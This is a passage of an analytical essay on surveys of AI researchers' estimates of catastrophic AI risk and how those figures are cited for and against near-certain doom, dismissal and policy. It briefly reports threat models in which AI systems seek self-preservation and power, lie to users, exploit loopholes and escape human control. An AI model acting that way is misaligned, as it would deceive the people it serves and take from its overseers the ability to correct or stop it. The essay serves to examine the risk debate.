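O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the ESPAI is wrong to ask researchers for probabilities, because this treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and the results conceal how uncertain and divided they are. Respondents also have no chance to describe the risk in their own terms. The team cites research on other technologies suggesting that people who work closely with a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

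Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk at 10–20%, but he is just as doubtful about the numbers. He told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Although the ESPAI answers are guesses, they show very clearly how divided researchers are. This division is hidden mainly because people tend to quote only one median. An open question about a single worry doesn't measure how likely respondents think extinction is. People who named misinformation may have thought extinction impossible, unlikely or quite probable.

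O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", whose dangers come mainly from how people use it, and not as a potential superintelligence. The survey answers support the claim that researchers focus on how people use AI, since nearly a quarter mentioned some form of misuse or overuse, but they do not show that researchers reject the possibility of superintelligence. In another survey the team discusses, Bao and colleagues found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, twice the share who were simply positive.

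### Do researchers know the arguments?

An AI researcher may be an expert on image recognition and know little about the case for catastrophic risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 people how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the 111 were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he recruited through a fellowship on AI risk.

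One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the term for Stuart Russell's point that a capable AI system will try to keep itself running whatever its goal. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which does not match his detailed results.) The term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, was unfamiliar to 58%. The alignment problem was better known, but a third were unfamiliar with it.

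People who knew these terms were usually more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. People who knew about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

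Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. His results fit that explanation, but they fit other explanations equally well. Worried people may read more about safety, and skeptics may see no reason to learn the vocabulary. The ten or so safety researchers could also account for much of the pattern, since they knew the terms far better than the others and were far less likely to think the risks overstated. People can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the sample agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of them did not know the usual name for this argument.

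Field ran one experiment that could separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned each person a short text, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news story about AI, and asked for their views before and after they read it. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, and a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for years of familiarity, so the experiment does not rule out Field's explanation. It also does not support the idea that a brief introduction to the arguments would make skeptical researchers much more worried.

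### What language models answer

In November 2026 Kauk put the ESPAI's general question about extinction or severe disempowerment to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, twice that of the human researchers. The models' answers also varied far less, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

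The models' agreement is less impressive than similar agreement among 241 people who had answered separately. Developers train the models on much of the same text, which probably includes the ESPAI results, other surveys and the estimates of famous researchers. In fact, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Developers also train models to respond in particular ways, which may push the answers closer together if the training methods are similar. Counting each model as a new expert would therefore mean counting many of the same human opinions again.

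The estimate from a typical model rose with price, from 7% at the lowest prices to about 13% at the highest. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so this could mean that more capable models assess the danger more accurately, but Kauk warns that price is an imperfect measure of ability. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, though the newer models' estimates were closer to one another. He proposes testing whether models trained without any published estimates still give similar answers.

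## Do the figures count against near-certain doom, or against dismissing the risk?

People cite the ESPAI both against the view that AI catastrophe is a fantasy and against the view that it is almost certain. The survey counts against the first view as long as it fairly records what researchers think, but it counts against the second only if their opinions are also good evidence about the danger itself, which is much harder to show.

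### Against dismissing the risk

The argument against dismissal has two premises:

- If only a fringe took the danger seriously, few people who publish AI research would give it a substantial probability.
- In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad.

The worry therefore extends beyond a fringe of researchers. But thousands of researchers can be wrong together, so the surveys don't establish whether the worry is justified.

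Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, denied the second premise in a September 2016 article in MIT Technology Review. Its headline was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. His evidence was a single survey question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). The question, sent to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered never.

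In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had asked about timing rather than danger. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that respondents who chose a longer wait saw no threat. Russell had given that answer himself, yet had been warning about the threat for years. In his reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting a personal insult against the philosopher Nick Bostrom and repeated that claims about the risk should rest on data, but he did not explain how a question about timing could provide that data.

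Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of the highly cited researchers in Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance to a bad outcome. That figure was also weaker than it looked, because it combined "on balance bad" with "extremely bad". In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome alone, which is better evidence against Etzioni's headline.

### The "half of AI researchers" claim

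A more dramatic statistic became popular in 2023. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, wrote on his website that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct from their inability to control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in Time. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin traced the statistic to the 2022 ESPAI question about losing control of AI. Only 162 people answered that question, and by his count 81 of them gave 10% or more. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had written in the New York Times that over 700 academics answered it, but that is roughly the number who took any part of the survey.

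AI Impacts showed the question to only a random fraction of respondents, so Sundin is wrong to dismiss the result because 162 is only 4% of the 4,271 people contacted. A random group of 162 leaves a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, but AI Impacts put the same question to a larger group in 2023, and 51% of 661 people gave a probability of 10% or more.

Harris and Tegmark's number was therefore about right, but their description of it was wrong. Like much of the press, they left out "severe disempowerment". They also used the version of the question that produced the highest answers. It would be accurate to say that about half of the researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance that people would lose control of AI and, as a result, die out or be permanently disempowered.

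Sundin has a better point about selective quotation. In 2022, 20% of respondents gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while 9% gave an extremely bad outcome those odds. Quoting only the second figure misrepresents the field's mood. But this doesn't justify dismissing the risk, since a person can expect AI to go well and still see a 10% chance of disaster.

### From an opinion to a treaty

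Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the same figures to support a stronger conclusion in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Countries would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, along with some kinds of research.

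They quote the 38% figure correctly, including the assumption that HLMI exists. Elsewhere they write that many experts see "around a 10% chance" of AI causing human extinction, and they argue that such a chance is unacceptable. This changes the survey answer, which was "at least 10%" for an extremely bad outcome. More importantly, they treat the experts' opinions as an estimate of the danger.

The case for the treaty depends on an estimate of how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up useful technology, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian rule. These drawbacks might be justified if the danger is large and a halt would reduce it enough, but the number of worried researchers doesn't establish that. The ESPAI respondents did not treat their own estimates as a reason to stop. In 2023, slightly more of them preferred faster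 progress than slower progress.

### Against near-certain doom

Scher and colleagues use the 10% figure to persuade people who don't share their institute's darker view. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out that view in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. People often attribute to Yudkowsky an estimate of 95% or more. The survey-based case against such confidence runs as follows:

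- Someone who is far more confident than most people who know a subject needs strong evidence that those people lack or have misjudged.
- The median researcher gave 5%, and at most about one in twenty went above 70%.
- Anyone at 95% therefore needs very strong evidence.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, raising the probability of doom from 5% to 95% requires evidence that is 361 times more likely if doom is coming than if it is not. The rule multiplies the old odds by this ratio. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds must increase by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361.

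That is a lot, but it is not impossible. Eight or nine independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each were twice as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one. Independent evidence is hard to find because arguments for doom tend to share assumptions, such as that a capable AI system will seek power, and if a shared assumption is false, all the arguments that rely on it fail.

The same arithmetic counts against confidently dismissing the risk. Moving from 5% down to 0.01% requires evidence that is about 526 times more likely if humanity is safe than if it is not. Moving from 5% to one in a million requires evidence that is more than 50,000 times more likely if humanity is safe.

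One reply is that the comparison is unfair, because the book's claim applies only if someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. A researcher could accept the claim and still answer 5% if they thought superintelligence would probably never be built that way.

Other ESPAI answers suggest that few respondents reasoned this way. The question with five outcomes is conditional on HLMI existing. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked 282 people how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow within thirty years of HLMI, and the median was 60%. If such machines had a 95% chance of killing everyone, the chance of an extremely bad outcome would be at least 57%. The median estimate for that outcome was 5%. Some respondents may expect safer methods by then, and medians from different questions don't combine exactly, but the gap is so wide that most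 respondents probably reject the claim that such machines would almost certainly kill everyone.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below "even chance" for only one trait, "take actions to attain power", which is a central step in the usual argument for extinction. This may be where respondents disagree with that argument.

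### Why the poll does not move the pessimists

Yudkowsky has long opposed a general policy of deferring to experts. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he argues that a whole field can be wrong when nobody in it gains from being right, and that an outsider can sometimes tell. On this view, a survey of researchers is a poor substitute for checking whether the argument for doom is sound.

Scher and colleagues make that argument briefly. Engineers do not write an AI system's goals into it. Training produces the system's behavior, and nobody can interpret the trained system well enough to know what it will do in new situations. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. Far harder problems may appear only once a system is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Field's finding that most of his sample did not know basic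 terms from AI safety gives this position some support, since those who had not heard the arguments could not have refuted them.

People who do know the arguments are not nearly certain of doom either. The safety leaders polled in 2026 gave a median estimate of 25%. Moving from 25% to 95% would still take evidence that is 57 times as likely if doom is coming as if it is not. They had every opportunity to hear the case for doom, and many work on the problem full time, so ignorance cannot explain why most of them were so far below 95%.

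Their lower figure may partly reflect hope that the world will change course. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as adding that most people "could die" in that case. Someone can agree with Yudkowsky about much of what a reckless project would cause and still give a moderate overall estimate, because the project may not go ahead or the safety research may succeed.

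### Does disagreement favor a middle figure?

Averaging many people's estimates works well when their mistakes are unrelated, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but it does not remove an error that everyone shares. The estimates run from 0% to 100%, and there is no one obvious middle to choose. For example, the 1,321 answers to the ESPAI's general question have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

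AI experts also disagreed widely in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where a quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The organizers paid participants to persuade one another, but few changed their minds even after arguing at length. This suggests that the available evidence is too weak to produce agreement.

The survey figures are weak evidence against both near-certain doom and dismissing the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 95% or 0.01% has to explain why so many informed people are badly mistaken, while someone who puts it at 5% has less to explain. But the figures can't show that 5% is a better estimate than 2% or 20%, and a sound argument for an extreme view would still outweigh them.

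### Should anyone use these numbers for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) cite the tournament figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the most detailed case against using such estimates at all. They write that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Human extinction from AI has no past cases, and the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution provide little evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence. Another way is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency changes with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. Forecasters are left with personal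 judgment, which deserves trust only if they have a good record on similar questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a long forecasting record could hide a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better one reliably. Exaggeration is easier to detect in estimates of 5%. If someone gives 5% to a hundred unrelated events and none of them happens, the estimates are suspect, because that would occur less than 1% of the time if they were right. It would be harder to find a hundred events that resemble the end of humanity.

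They also suspect that the estimates are too high. Many people enter AI research because they believe it can change the world, which may make it easier for them to imagine a catastrophe. This could affect every ESPAI respondent, including those who had hardly thought about the risk. Another reason they give is that some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, which encourages higher estimates. This reason doesn't apply to the ESPAI respondents because nobody scores their answers.

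Thomas Dietterich doubts that respondents analyse the risk carefully, and he told Scientific American that he would therefore prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that there is no alternative to guessing, because a government is betting on how large the danger is whether it restricts AI or leaves it alone. When no trustworthy model exists, she would often rather have guesses from many fairly well-informed people than the deciding official's unstated guess. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defends using probabilities for rare and unprecedented events.

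Grace is right that ignoring the estimates is not neutral, because the objection that nobody can justify 5% applies equally to "practically zero". Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger against policies that restrict people's freedom, because they think a government should not impose such restrictions based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on openly released AI models. Their case is much weaker against paying for research, and the two sides are close on this, since Grace also thinks that urgent, dedicated analysis is often a better response to the estimates than acting on the exact numbers.

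### The respondents' record as forecasters

Nobody can check the extinction estimates, but the same people also predicted when AI would reach particular milestones. Their dates for mathematics were distant. VentureBeat reported that the 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem. The combined forecast reached 50% at those points, in about 2045 and 2050. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives an earlier survey forecast of 2066 for a similar theorem milestone.

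To meet the open-problem milestone, a system given a list of famous unsolved problems would have to "solve one without more input from humans". The theorem milestone requires a system to think of theorems itself and prove them "routinely and autonomously", to the standard of top journals. A proof that a mathematician finds with an AI system's help would therefore meet neither milestone.

AI has at times progressed quickly in mathematics. Grace and colleagues note that a report from April 2024 still placed AI behind people in competition-level mathematics, and that three months later the AI system AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That result did not meet either milestone, because contest problems have known solutions.

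A forecast that gives a 50% chance of success by a certain date also leaves some chance of success long before it, so one early result would not prove the forecast wrong. The earlier forecasts in Asterisk's table included dates that were too late and dates that were too early. AI could transcribe speech as well as a person in 2022, four years ahead of the forecast, but it had not matched human telephone bankers by 2022, as forecast. Grace and colleagues write that these experts do not seem to be accurate forecasters across the range of questions.

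Respondents who underestimated the speed of AI progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. Inferring that they did requires assuming that faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. That may well be true, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research, though AI could also speed up that research. But the question with five outcomes already assumes HLMI, so a respondent who learns that it will come in 2030 instead of 2047 would not necessarily have a reason to change their answer.

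The survey evidence is mixed on whether earlier forecasts for HLMI go with higher estimates of risk. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others and also gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment. But when the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the answers about extinction hardly changed. The missed milestones are a good reason to distrust the respondents' dates and some reason to trust their risk estimates less, but they do not show whether those estimates are too low or too high.

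### A moderate forecast and a large risk

A 5% estimate is a moderate forecast, since it leaves a 95% chance that the disaster won't happen. It is still an enormous risk. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction corresponds to 400 million expected deaths. If only a fifth of the 5% stood for extinction and the rest for permanent disempowerment, the figure would still be 80 million.

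This difference helps explain the public alarm of September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios observed that in an AI lab such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but hardly anyone would accept the same odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. In 2023, Sundin had objected to the plane comparison because nobody had a blueprint for superintelligence. He thought asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about jumbo jet safety.

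His objection is a good reason to doubt the number, since engineers can test a plane and the ESPAI respondents had nothing similar to test. It is a weaker reason to ignore the risk, because if 5% is ten times too high, the chance is still 1 in 200, which would be intolerable in a plane.
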